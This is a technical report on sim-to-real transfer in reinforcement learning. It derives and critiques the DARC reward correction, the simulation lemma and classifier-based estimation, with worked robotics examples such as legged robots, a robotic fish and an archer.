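# Sim-to-real transfer by reward correction: when a policy trained in a simulator is guaranteed to be near-optimal in the real domain

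## What problem does a simulator create for a learned policy?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, a reward signal scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the controller to do more of whatever scored well. This can take millions of trials, which would wear out a real robot, so engineers usually train the controller in a simulator and then move it to the robot, a step called sim-to-real transfer. Transfer goes wrong when the controller has learned to rely on an error in the simulator, such as a floor with too much grip. One remedy is to change the reward rather than the simulator, subtracting points for events that are more likely in the simulator than in reality. Under certain conditions, the resulting controller is provably close to the best possible one for the real robot.

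### Two domains that differ in their dynamics

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states s (such as a walking robot's joint angles, speeds and body tilt), a set of actions a (motor commands), a reward r(s, a), a starting state, and the *dynamics* p(s' | s, a), which are the probabilities of the next state s' given the current state and action. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of choosing each action in each state, and is now nearly always a neural network. An *episode* is one run of the policy for H steps, where H is the *horizon*, and the *return* is the total reward from that episode. Both the policy and the dynamics can be random, so a policy is judged by its average return over many episodes, called its *value*.

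*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) introduced the reward-correction method DARC (Domain Adaptation with Rewards from Classifiers). It treats transfer as a problem about two such processes. The *source domain* is the environment used for training, usually a simulator, and the *target domain* is the environment where the policy must work. The two share their states, actions, rewards and starting states, and differ only in their dynamics, p_S in the source and p_T in the target. A policy π therefore has two values, V_S(π) in the source and V_T(π) in the target, and training gives information only about V_S(π).

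Assuming that the simulator and the real domain differ only in their dynamics is an idealisation. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same set-up but notes that a real robot may also perceive its surroundings differently from a simulated one. Still, mismatched dynamics are common enough to deserve separate treatment, because simulators tend to leave out parts of the physics, especially contact between objects.

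This report uses two measures of how far the simulated and real dynamics differ. When a walking robot takes a long stride, for example, its foot might hold with probability 0.9 and slip with probability 0.1 in the simulator, but hold with probability 0.8 and slip with probability 0.2 on the real floor.

*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities, here ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. It is also the largest possible difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

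The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) from source to target is the average of log(p_S / p_T) over outcomes drawn from the source, here 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.037. It isn't symmetric, since swapping the two floors gives 0.044, and it has no upper limit. If the real foot never held, the total variation would be 0.9 but the KL divergence would be infinite, because the simulator would regularly produce an event that has zero probability in reality.

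Many current algorithms maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness in the policy's actions. The bonus at each step is the entropy of the action choice, −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s), and the sum of rewards and bonuses over an episode is the *entropy-regularised return*. A step with reward 1 and an even choice between two actions counts as 1 + ln 2 ≈ 1.69, while a step with the same reward and no randomness counts as 1. Eysenbach and colleagues state their theorem in terms of J_S(π) and J_T(π), the average entropy-regularised returns in the source and the target. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number normally doesn't change which policy is best, but here it can, because the bonus stays the same size. If every reward is multiplied by a hundred, the bonus has little effect.

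### How training finds the errors

A flawed simulator would do less harm if policies ran into its flaws at random. They don't. Write the simulated value as

V_S(π) = V_T(π) + error(π).

Training increases the simulated return, either by finding a policy that is really good or by finding one whose return the simulator greatly overestimates. The simulated return alone doesn't distinguish the two. If a thousand policies are each worth exactly 5 in reality, and the simulator's estimate of each is off by a random amount between −2 and +2, the average error is about zero, but the policy with the highest simulated return will appear to be worth almost 7. Searching over more policies makes this worse, because there are more errors to choose from.

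*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) tests policies trained in a neural network simulator of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The network predicts the robot's next state, then runs forward on its own predictions. Singh rebuilt a published system of this kind, fitted it to 200 seconds of recorded trotting, trained policies inside it, and ran those policies in a separate physics model of the robot. The policies fell in all 80 episodes in the physics model, although at most 0.2% of 512 episodes inside the learned simulators had ended in a fall.

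The policies failed because the robot never falls in the recording, which left the part of the network that predicts falls with no example to learn from. Policy training then drifted into motions far from anything recorded. By Singh's measure, the failed policies' states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the published system's own walking policy. In those motions, the simulator kept the robot upright whatever it did.

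These results call for some caution because the test used no hardware, and its "real" domain was itself a simulator that Singh built by hand. The policies also fell partly because they were trained only briefly, on a 2017 laptop. Even the best policies in the study, trained in the original developers' version of the simulator, fell in 31% to 45% of episodes. The gap between almost never and always is still very large.

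Making the simulator more accurate on average does not reliably fix this. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the released simulator on data from the physics model. All 18 predicted that physics better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk, while the original had produced policies that walked. Prediction error along recorded motions is a poor guide to how the simulator behaves in the states a policy reaches during training.

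This problem is not specific to neural networks. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who breed programs and virtual creatures by artificial selection. In one, Karl Sims tried to evolve swimmers. His simulator first used a simple numerical method that worked well for typical motion, and evolution produced creatures that exploited the method's errors by moving in atypical ways.

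### What "near-optimal in the target" means

Call the best policy for the target domain the *target optimum*, π*. A policy π̂ is near-optimal in the target, with tolerance η, if

J_T(π̂) ≥ J_T(π*) − η.

Results about reward alone use V_T in place of J_T. When an algorithm learns from random samples, as in Wagenmaker and colleagues' definition, the inequality has to hold only with high probability.

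A policy's performance is judged against the best achievable in the target domain. This is a stricter test than whether the policy does about as well in reality as in simulation. A robot that stands still would presumably pass the weaker test, since it will behave much the same on a real floor as in any decent simulator, but it is useless. In Singh's tests, standing still scored 0.069 on a walking measure, compared with 0.942 for the published policy.

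The definition is also weaker than it may sound. If returns range from 0 to 100, every policy is near-optimal with η = 100, so a guarantee is only meaningful when η is compared with the scale of the returns. The definition also concerns average returns, so a policy that wrecks the robot once in a thousand episodes can pass unless the reward penalizes wrecks heavily. And when J_T is the measure, a policy can make up for some lost reward by acting more randomly.

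### The simulation lemma

The oldest guarantee for transfer goes by the name of the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to a 2002 paper on exploration by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, let episodes last H steps, and suppose that at every state and every action the total variation between p_S and p_T is at most ε_sim. Then for every policy π,

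|V_T(π) − V_S(π)| ≤ ε_sim · H(H − 1)/2.

(Constants differ between papers. Lobel and Parr measure the mismatch by the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation, so their version has a 4 where this one has a 2. Wagenmaker and colleagues use the slightly looser H² ε_sim.)

The proof replaces the source dynamics with the target dynamics one transition at a time, from the first to the last. When the k-th transition changes, everything before it stays the same, and the distribution of the next state shifts by at most ε_sim in total variation. The reward still to come after that transition is between 0 and H − k, so this replacement changes the value by at most ε_sim(H − k). Summing these bounds over the whole episode gives ε_sim H(H − 1)/2. The bound grows with the square of the horizon because a longer episode has more transitions where the two domains can differ, and more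 reward left for each difference to affect.

The lemma compares one policy across two domains. Near-optimality compares two policies in one domain, and getting from one to the other costs a factor of two. Let π_S be the best policy for the source, the one that ideal training in the simulator would deliver. Its loss in the target splits up as

V_T(π*) − V_T(π_S) = [V_T(π*) − V_S(π*)] + [V_S(π*) − V_S(π_S)] + [V_S(π_S) − V_T(π_S)].

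The middle bracket can't be positive, because π_S is the best policy in the source. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the simulator underestimates the value of the target optimum, π*, plus the amount by which it overestimates the value of the trained policy, π_S. The lemma bounds each amount separately, so the total loss is at most ε_sim · H(H − 1). The overestimate for π_S is the exploitation that Singh measured. The underestimate for π* needs a different remedy, because penalising a policy for exploiting the simulator does not help a good policy whose value the simulator underestimates.

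ANYmal's controller sends 50 commands a second, so two seconds of walking is an episode of H = 100 steps, with a maximum return of 100. Suppose the simulator is within ε_sim = 0.001 of reality everywhere. The value of any policy then differs between the domains by at most 0.001 × 100 × 99/2 = 4.95, and the trained policy loses at most twice that, 9.9 of the possible 100, which is a useful guarantee. With ε_sim = 0.01, the bound on the loss rises to 99, which guarantees almost nothing.

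Part of this is slack in the algebra, which Lobel and Parr removed. The stepwise argument charges for a fresh disagreement at every step, even in runs where the two domains have already parted. They instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − ε_sim of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps at least (1 − ε_sim)^t is left, and summing the remainder over an episode gives

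|V_T(π) − V_S(π)| ≤ H − [1 − (1 − ε_sim)^H] / ε_sim.

For H = 100 and ε_sim = 0.01 this comes to 36.6 in place of 49.5, and the permitted loss of the trained policy falls from 99 to about 73. That is better, though hardly reassuring. And there is no more slack to remove from the gap for a single policy, because a very simple pair of domains attains it. In one of them, a state with reward 1 lasts forever. In the other, that state leaks with probability ε_sim per step into a dead end with reward 0. (This example settles the matter for one policy's gap; it doesn't show that the doubled figure for the trained policy is the best possible.)

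### Why closeness everywhere is too much to ask

Even a modest task requires a very accurate simulator. Singh's test episodes last 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps. To limit the permitted loss to 5% of the maximum return, ε_sim would have to be about 0.00005.

A more basic problem is that ε_sim is a maximum over all states and actions, so a single state-action pair can determine it. Eysenbach and colleagues use a small grid world in which the target has an obstacle that the source lacks. From a square next to the obstacle, the agent can move through it in the source but is blocked in the target. The total variation distance between the two next-state distributions is then 1, so ε_sim = 1 and the lemma gives no useful guarantee, even though the domains agree everywhere else and a policy that walks around the obstacle has the same value in both.

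Total variation also ignores distance. If a simulated joint moves to 0.500 radians and the real joint moves to 0.501, with no noise in either, the two distributions don't overlap. The total variation is therefore 1 again, even though an engineer would consider the simulator excellent.

Wagenmaker and colleagues show that a mismatch between the simulator and the real domain can also cause problems in practice. They construct a simulator and two candidate real domains, both within ε_sim of it. A learner starts with the simulator's best policy and explores the real domain by deviating from it at random. The number of real episodes it needs before its expected loss drops below ε_sim/32 in both candidates grows like 2^H. In their physical experiment, a robot arm had to push a puck, and a policy transferred directly from the simulator failed in all six trials.

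In the proof, though, the mismatch matters only at states and actions that π* or the trained policy reaches. The lemma requires closeness everywhere because nobody knows in advance which policy training will produce, and training favors policies that reach states and actions where the simulator gives higher returns than the real domain would. A guarantee with weaker requirements would have to limit which states and actions the trained policy reaches.

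### Better simulators, or more careful policies

Engineers have two standard responses to the gap. *System identification* tunes the simulator's parameters to match measurements of the real system. *Domain randomisation* trains one policy across many versions of the simulator with randomly varied parameters, in the hope that the real system will behave like another version.

Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, used both methods on a soft robotic fish. They swung the tail in air at four frequencies to measure its stiffness, and fitted fifteen fluid coefficients to recordings of free swimming. During training, they varied the tail's stiffness and damping by up to 15% and the fluid coefficients by up to 20%.

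Both methods have known weaknesses. Morgenstein (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, points out that parameters identified for one simulator may not carry over to another, because the software solves the physics differently. Eysenbach and colleagues observe that domain randomisation is sensitive to the choice of parameters and ranges. Its proven guarantees also need assumptions about the family of simulators. Neither method helps much if no parameter setting matches reality, which is the situation Wagenmaker and colleagues assume.

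The fish is an example. Its fluid model has no wake and computes thrust from the speed of the tail alone, so a wide, slow stroke and a tiny, fast flutter can produce the same simulated thrust. Policies that controlled the motor directly settled on the flutter, at frequencies where nobody had checked the model. Maloney and colleagues never tested a fluttering policy in the water, so its failure there is a prediction. They prevented fluttering by routing the policy's commands through a signal generator whose maximum frequency was the highest they had used to fit the fluid model. Without further tuning, the restricted policy brought the real fish within 5 cm of 11 out of 22 stationary targets in an outdoor pool, although the simulated motor it had trained on bore little resemblance to the real one. The simulator was far too inaccurate by the standard of the simulation lemma, but restricting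 the policy seems to have compensated for much of the error.

A frequency limit works when the engineers already know which motions to distrust. In 2012 Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux published the *transferability approach*, which learns this from experience. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes a transferability function that takes a description of a candidate behaviour and returns a score for how well its simulation matches reality. A few trials on the real robot supply the data for this function, and the search in simulation then favours behaviours with good scores. According to *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018), the approach assumes that simulators are accurate for some policies, such as slow and stable gaits, and inaccurate for others, such as highly dynamic ones. About ten real trials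 were enough for a four-legged walker, and 25 for a six-legged robot with a damaged leg.

According to the same survey, the biggest weakness of this approach is that it overlooks any policy whose real performance differs from its simulated performance. If the best real gait is a dynamic one that the simulator gets wrong, the search will miss it. Eysenbach and colleagues cite the 2012 work by Koos and colleagues as a forerunner of their own. Their correction scores single transitions instead of whole behaviours and comes with a proof, but it still favours behaviour on which the two domains agree.

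## How is the simulator's reward corrected, and where does the correction come from?

Each time the simulated robot moves from state s to a next state s' after action a, DARC adds the *reward correction*

Δr(s, a, s') = log p_T(s' | s, a) − log p_S(s' | s, a)

to the ordinary reward, with natural logarithms. If the transition is equally likely in both domains, the correction is zero. It is negative if the transition is more likely in the simulator than in reality, and positive if it is more likely in reality. Take the walking robot whose foot holds with probability 0.9 in the simulator and 0.8 on the real floor. When the simulated foot holds, the robot's reward changes by ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ −0.118, and when it slips, by ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ +0.693.

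The policy can't choose to slip to collect the bonus, because it chooses the stride and not its outcome. Over many simulated strides the corrections average −0.037, which is minus the KL divergence between the outcome distributions on the two floors. A KL divergence is never negative, so the average correction for an action is never positive, and it penalizes actions whose outcome probabilities differ between the simulator and reality. The correction is minus infinity for a simulated transition that can't happen in reality, such as walking through the obstacle in the grid world.

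Nobody knows p_T exactly, or there would be no gap to correct, so DARC estimates Δr from data with a pair of classifiers.

### The derivation

The logarithm comes from a way of treating control as a problem in probability, which Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviews at length. Write τ for a *trajectory*, the full list of states and actions in one episode. Instead of asking for the policy with the highest return, one writes down a desired probability for every trajectory and looks for the policy that comes closest to it. Eysenbach and colleagues use the target dynamics for the desired distribution:

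p(τ) = (1/Z) · p₁(s₁) · Π p_T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) · exp(Σ r(s_t, a_t)).

Here p₁ is the distribution of starting states, the product and the sum run over the steps of the episode, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A trajectory gets a high probability if the real world would readily produce it and if it earns a lot. Each extra point of reward multiplies its weight by e, about 2.72. Levine arrives at the exponential by imagining a yes-or-no event at every step, "this step was optimal", which comes out yes with probability exp(r), and then keeping only the trajectories where every answer is yes. (That reading needs rewards of zero or less. The formula itself doesn't.)

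The policy, meanwhile, practises in the simulator, where it generates trajectories with probability

q(τ) = p₁(s₁) · Π p_S(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) · π(a_t | s_t).

DARC looks for the policy that minimises the KL divergence from q to p, which is the average of log q(τ) − log p(τ) over trajectories drawn from q. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

log q(τ) = log p₁(s₁) + Σ [log p_S(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) + log π(a_t | s_t)]

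log p(τ) = log p₁(s₁) + Σ [log p_T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) + r(s_t, a_t)] − log Z.

Subtract the lower line from the upper one. The starting-state terms cancel, because the two domains start episodes in the same way, and what remains is

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q Σ [log p_S − log p_T + log π − r] + log Z

= −E_q Σ [r − log π + Δr] + log Z,

where E_q is the average over simulated episodes. The policy has no influence on Z, so minimising the divergence means maximising the average of r − log π + Δr, summed over the episode. The average of −log π is the entropy bonus, so the first two terms add up to J_S(π).

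If the simulator were perfect, log p_S and log p_T would cancel too, leaving ordinary entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. When they don't cancel, their difference remains as the reward correction.

It remains to average Δr. At a given state and action the simulator draws s' from p_S, so the mean correction there is

Σ_{s'} p_S(s' | s, a) · log [p_T(s' | s, a) / p_S(s' | s, a)] = −KL(p_S ‖ p_T).

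Summing over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator gives minus the *mismatch cost* D(π), the expected total KL divergence from source to target dynamics over an episode. DARC's whole objective is then

maximise J_S(π) − D(π).

KL(q ‖ p) is practical to use because it is an average over simulated episodes, which are easy to generate. The opposite divergence, KL(p ‖ q), would be an average over desired trajectories, which nobody can sample without first solving the task. Because the correction applies to individual transitions, any algorithm that maximises entropy-regularised return can use it without modification. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) groups DARC with later methods that also treat the mismatch one transition at a time, some by penalising suspect source transitions and others by discarding them.

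### A shortcut that works only in the simulator

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a shortcut or by a longer route. The longer route earns a reward of 6 in both the simulator and reality. The shortcut earns 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and it succeeds with probability 0.9 in the simulator but only 0.1 in reality. Its average reward is therefore 9 in the simulator and 1 in reality, so a policy trained in the simulator on the uncorrected reward takes the shortcut, even though the longer route is better in reality.

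| Outcome | Probability in simulator | Probability in reality | Reward | Δr | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut succeeds | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | −2.197 | 7.803 |
| Shortcut fails | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | +2.197 | 2.197 |
| Long way | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The correction is ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.197 on success and +2.197 on failure, so its average in the simulator is 0.9 × (−2.197) + 0.1 × 2.197 = −1.758. This lowers the shortcut's value from 9 to 7.24, which is the right direction but not enough to bring it below 6.

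With the entropy bonus, the best policy chooses each route with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. The correction reduces how often this policy takes the shortcut from 95% to 78% of episodes, but the optimal policy in the target domain takes it in fewer than 1%.

The correction does fix the decision when the simulator is less wrong. If the simulated chance of success were 0.7, the shortcut would look worth 7 before the correction and 5.97 after it, just below the value of the long way. But the correction helps only in a narrow range, because below 0.6 the plain reward already gives the right answer, and above roughly 0.705 the corrected reward gives the wrong one. A worse simulator can even make the corrected shortcut look better. At a simulated success rate of 0.99, the average correction grows to −2.22, but the average reward grows more, to 9.9, so the corrected value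 is 7.68.

The effect of the correction depends on the units of the reward, which the derivation takes as given. Suppose the designer had scored the same routes 1 and 0.6 instead of 10 and 6. The correction would still be −1.758, because it depends only on probabilities. The corrected shortcut would then be worth 0.9 − 1.758 = −0.86, and the long way would come out well ahead. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Return Augmented Decision Transformer for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, make the choice of units explicit. They put exp(Σ r/η) in the desired distribution, so the correction is multiplied by η when it is added to the reward. In the original units, multiplying the correction by a penalty weight λ above 1.71 would put the long way ahead.

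### The desired distribution is not the best policy's behaviour

The desired distribution is another reason the shortcut survives. The unnormalised weights are 0.1 × e^10 ≈ 2,203 for a successful shortcut, 0.9 × e^0 = 0.9 for a failed one, and e^6 ≈ 403 for the long way. Dividing each weight by their sum gives a probability of about 84% for successful shortcuts, 15% for the long way, and almost nothing for failures.

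No policy could behave like that in the real domain, where nine shortcuts out of ten fail. The exponential has reweighted the random outcomes of the robot's actions as well as its choice of actions. Levine describes the problem as an agent that assumes it has some control over the dynamics as well as its own actions. With even a little of that control, the agent would remove the bad outcomes of risky actions and then take the risks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism an artifact of exact inference.

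This problem does not arise in a deterministic world. Each action has one outcome, so there are no chance outcomes to reweight, and the desired distribution is exactly that of the trajectories the entropy-regularised optimum produces. Later papers tend to apply this description to the general case. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the desired distribution as that of the target-optimal policy's trajectories, and Wang and colleagues describe DARC as matching those trajectories. This description is wrong when the dynamics are random, and the shortcut example shows that the error can be large.

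Levine removes the risk-seeking by fixing the dynamics of q(τ) at the true transition probabilities and letting only its policy vary, while keeping the optimistic p(τ). The dynamics terms then cancel, and minimising the divergence gives the ordinary entropy-regularised optimum. DARC also fixes the dynamics of q(τ), but at the simulator's values, because q(τ) comes from the simulator. If the simulator makes lucky outcomes too likely, its errors move q(τ) towards the desired distribution. A simulator in which the shortcut nearly always works is much closer to the 84% of lucky successes than the real domain is, which is why the corrected value rose when the simulator got worse.

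The derivation also doesn't involve running the policy in the real domain. The divergence compares simulated behaviour with an ideal, and Guo and colleagues stress that a policy whose simulated trajectories match the ideal may still behave differently when deployed. They therefore treat DARC's simulated trajectories as demonstrations and train another policy to reproduce them under the target dynamics. A guarantee about the real return of DARC's own policy requires a separate argument.

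### What the correction measures

In an article for a general audience, Eysenbach (2020), in *Maintaining the illusion of reality*, describes the aim as a policy that stays ignorant of whether it is in the simulator or in the real world. This can be made exact. Imagine an observer who sees the robot take the shortcut and considers the two domains equally likely. If the shortcut succeeds, Bayes' rule moves the odds to nine to one in favour of the simulator. The observer's log-odds for the real domain have changed by −2.197, which is Δr. The same holds for any transition and any starting odds: the correction is the amount by which seeing s' shifts the log-odds towards the real domain, given s and a. (This is also what makes it possible to estimate Δr with classifiers.)

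Eysenbach and colleagues state the average version as the difference between the next state's mutual information with "target" and its mutual information with "source". Taken literally, this difference is always zero, because with only two domains, knowing whether one is in the target is the same as knowing whether one is in the source. The log-odds statement is therefore the better one to use.

They also interpret the mismatch cost in terms of the code used to store past transitions. An efficient code gives likely events shorter descriptions, ideally −log₂ P bits for an event of probability P. A code designed for the real domain therefore uses 3.32 bits for a successful shortcut, while one designed for the simulator uses 0.15. Recording a simulated success with the real-domain code takes 3.17 extra bits, and recording a failure takes 3.17 fewer. Since successes are nine times as common as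 failures in the simulator, the average excess is 2.54 bits per shortcut attempt, which converts to the same 1.758 in natural logarithms. A policy has a low mismatch cost when a code designed for the real domain compresses its simulated experience well.

The last interpretation bears most directly on whether the corrected return can be trusted. Fix a policy, leave the entropy bonus aside, and write R for the total reward of an episode. The average of e^R in the target can be rewritten as an average over source episodes, if each episode is weighted by how much more likely it is in the target. The logarithm of that weight is the sum of the corrections, so

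log E_T[exp(R)] = log E_S[exp(R + Σ Δr)] ≥ E_S[R + Σ Δr].

The equality requires the coverage condition that every transition possible in the target is also possible in the source. The inequality is Jensen's (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms). The corrected return in the simulator is therefore a lower bound on a quantity defined entirely in the real domain, which seems to be the guarantee we want.

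log E_T[exp(R)] isn't the average real return. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that for small returns it is roughly the mean plus half the variance, so it favours gambles. The real shortcut has a mean of 1 and a variance of 9, which gives 5.5, but the returns here are too large for the approximation. The exact value is ln(0.1 × e^10 + 0.9) ≈ 7.70. DARC's 7.24 is indeed below that, but both numbers are above 6, and the true average is 1. Making the bound perfectly tight would raise the shortcut's score from 7.24 to 7.70 and so favour it even more strongly.

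Economists and control theorists know a more general form of the relation behind this bound. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) gives it as a duality formula: log E_p[e^h] is the largest value of E_q[h] − KL(q ‖ p) over all distributions q that put no probability where p has none. In DARC, p stands for the real domain, q for the simulator and h for the return. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) uses the same inequality to train risk-sensitive policies, and shows that the slack is exactly the KL divergence from q to the distribution proportional to p·e^h. For the shortcut, the slack is 7.70 − 7.24 = 0.46. It would be zero if the simulator matched the distribution proportional to p·e^h, in which 99.96% of attempts succeed.

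Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that maximising the lower bound may in practice avoid the risk-seeking that the exact quantity would encourage, but they leave the question open. It doesn't avoid it in the shortcut example, though it may in other cases. *Mismatched No More* changes the objective so that the bound applies to the average return itself. It keeps the correction but replaces each reward with its logarithm, which requires rewards to be positive. Suppose a failed shortcut pays 1 instead of 0, so that its real average is 1.9. Its new score is 0.9 × ln 10 + 0.1 × ln 1 − 1.758 ≈ 0.31, which is below the log of its real average, ln 1.9 ≈ 0.64. The long way scores ln 6 ≈ 1.79, so it ranks higher. Under DARC's objective, the shortcut would still rank higher, at 7.34 to 6.

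### The archery illustration

Eysenbach and colleagues illustrate the correction with an archer who practises outdoors and competes indoors. The target stands 70 metres to the north, and the archer chooses only the angle of the shot. Outdoors, the wind pushes the arrow sideways by a random amount with a mean and standard deviation of 1 metre. Indoors, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.3 metres. The reward is minus the distance by which the arrow misses the target. The best aim is about 0.8 degrees to the left outdoors and straight ahead indoors.

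They trained the classifiers on 10,000 shots from each range, at random angles within 2 degrees of straight ahead, and plotted the corrected reward for each angle. The angle with the best corrected reward had a poor ordinary reward on the windy range but did well indoors. In the plot, the method appears to cancel out the wind.

According to the appendix, the plotted value for each angle is the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward over shots, whereas DARC's objective averages the corrected rewards directly. The appendix reports that the plain mean gave no meaningful results, perhaps because it is only a loose lower bound.

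Under the stated distributions, changing the angle shifts where the arrow lands by the same amount on both ranges and stretches the effect of the wind equally on both, so the KL divergence from the outdoor to the indoor distribution doesn't depend on the angle. It is ln 0.3 + (1² + 1²)/(2 × 0.3²) − ½ ≈ 9.4 for every shot. An exact correction therefore lowers the average score of every angle by 9.4 and doesn't change their order. Aiming 0.8 degrees left scores about −0.8 − 9.4 = −10.2, and aiming straight scores about −1.2 − 9.4 = −10.6.

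The plotted quantity behaves differently because log E_S[exp(R + Σ Δr)] equals log E_T[exp(R)], by the equality above. With accurate classifiers, the corrected curve for the windy range must therefore coincide with the indoor curve. Reweighting episodes guarantees this however bad the simulator is, as long as the coverage condition holds. DARC trains on the average instead, which can correct a policy only if some of the available behaviours have a lower mismatch penalty than others, and here none do. An archer trained on the average would keep allowing for the wind and miss the indoor target by about a metre.

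## How is the correction estimated from data?

DARC estimates Δr with classifiers trained on examples labelled by domain, which is possible because the correction is a shift in the log-odds between the two domains. One alternative is to fit one model to the real dynamics and another to the simulator's, then subtract their log-probabilities. This is harder because it requires an accurate probability for every possible next state, and states can have many dimensions (the simulated four-legged "ant" in the DARC experiments has 111).

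### Two classifiers in place of a dynamics model

Pool some simulated and real transitions, and label each with its domain, S or T. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a transition from the pool is a real one is

P(T | s, a, s') = p_T(s' | s, a) · P(s, a | T) · P(T) / P(s, a, s').

The same formula holds for S. Dividing the two cancels the denominator:

P(T | s, a, s') / P(S | s, a, s') = [p_T(s' | s, a) / p_S(s' | s, a)] · [P(s, a | T) P(T) / (P(s, a | S) P(S))].

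By Bayes' rule again, the last bracket equals P(T | s, a) / P(S | s, a). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

Δr = log [P(T | s, a, s') / P(S | s, a, s')] − log [P(T | s, a) / P(S | s, a)].

Each term on the right is the log-odds from a binary classifier. One classifier takes the whole transition as input, while the other takes only the state and action. Neither has to predict a next state.

We can confirm the formula with a table of counts. Suppose the walking robot has taken 2,000 strides in the simulator and 200 on the real floor, each starting from the same state. Its foot holds on a long stride with probability 0.9 in the simulator and 0.8 in reality, as before. On a short stride it holds with probability 0.96 in both.

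| Stride and outcome | Simulated | Real | Log-odds given s, a, s' | Log-odds given s, a | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, holds | 900 | 40 | −3.114 | −2.996 | −0.118 |
| Long, slips | 100 | 10 | −2.303 | −2.996 | +0.693 |
| Short, holds | 960 | 144 | −1.897 | −1.897 | 0 |
| Short, slips | 40 | 6 | −1.897 | −1.897 | 0 |

The differences for the long stride are exactly ln(0.8/0.9) and ln(0.2/0.1), and the short stride gets no correction.

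With the first classifier alone, the average penalty would be 3.03 for the long stride and 1.90 for the short stride. The gap of 1.14 is about thirty times the true gap of 0.037. Nearly all of it arises because the real robot took three short strides for every long one, an imbalance that has nothing to do with the floor. The second classifier measures this imbalance so that the subtraction can remove it. Some imbalance is almost unavoidable, because different dynamics lead even the same policy into different states.

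Eysenbach and colleagues tested this by removing the second classifier. The method then did considerably worse on the "broken reacher", a simulated seven-joint arm with one joint that works in the source but not in the target. They draw the same conclusion from their other tasks.

The subtraction also removes the effect of having ten times as many simulated transitions as real ones, provided both classifiers train on the same proportions. Different proportions would shift the reward at every step by the same constant. That would be harmless in episodes of fixed length, but when a fall ends the episode, a constant bonus or penalty per step changes the incentive to stay upright.

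The classifiers also have to output accurate probabilities, which is harder than getting most labels right. A classifier that labeled every stride in the table "simulated" would be right 91% of the time but useless for computing Δr. DARC trains both classifiers with the standard cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the outputs equal the true probabilities.

### The DARC algorithm

DARC keeps two *replay buffers*, stores of past transitions, one for each domain. It then repeats the following steps.

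1. Run the current policy in the simulator and add the new transition to the source buffer.
2. On every tenth iteration, also run the policy in the target domain and add that transition to the target buffer.
3. Draw a batch from both buffers, add random noise to the inputs, and update the two classifiers.
4. Compute Δr for simulated transitions and add it to their rewards.
5. Update the policy on these simulated transitions.

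For the last step, Eysenbach and colleagues use *soft actor-critic*, a standard algorithm for maximising entropy-regularised return. It trains one network, the critic, to estimate the return that follows each action, and another, the actor, to favour actions with high estimates. It can learn from stored transitions, so each simulated step can be used in many updates.

The algorithm uses the real transitions only to train the classifiers, so the policy never learns from them directly. It never uses the rewards from those transitions, which helps when a real robot has no sensor to measure its progress. But the robot still has to run a partly trained policy to collect the transitions. At ten simulated steps per real step, a million simulated steps require 100,000 real ones, or about 33 minutes of motion, including any falls, at ANYmal's 50 commands a second. On one task, in which a simulated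 cheetah has a wall behind it in the target domain, 30 simulated steps per real step worked much better than ten.

In the implementation, the policy first trains without the correction, for 100,000 iterations on most tasks, which made learning slightly more stable. The first classifier's log-odds are the second classifier's log-odds plus the output of another network. Subtracting the second classifier's log-odds from the first's therefore leaves that network's output as the correction. This avoids computing a small number as the difference between two large, separately learned ones.

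During a run on the broken reacher, Eysenbach and colleagues recorded the average estimated correction. It fell steadily through the first 100,000 steps, while the policy was training on the uncorrected reward and learning to use the joint that does not work in the target domain. Once the correction was added to the reward, the average rose and reached zero after about a million steps.

### What the input noise does to the correction

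The noise in step 3 is meant to keep a large network from memorising the small target buffer. On the broken reacher, DARC did poorly with little or no noise and with too much. All the main experiments used Gaussian noise with an untuned standard deviation of 1.

This noise also changes what the classifiers estimate. For the noiseless joint that moves to 0.500 radians in the simulator and 0.501 in reality, the exact correction is minus infinity. With noise of standard deviation 1 on s', the classifiers compare two broad bell curves whose centres are 0.001 apart. For centres a distance d apart, the correction at the simulated outcome is −d²/2, here −0.0000005. (This leaves aside the noise on s and a.)

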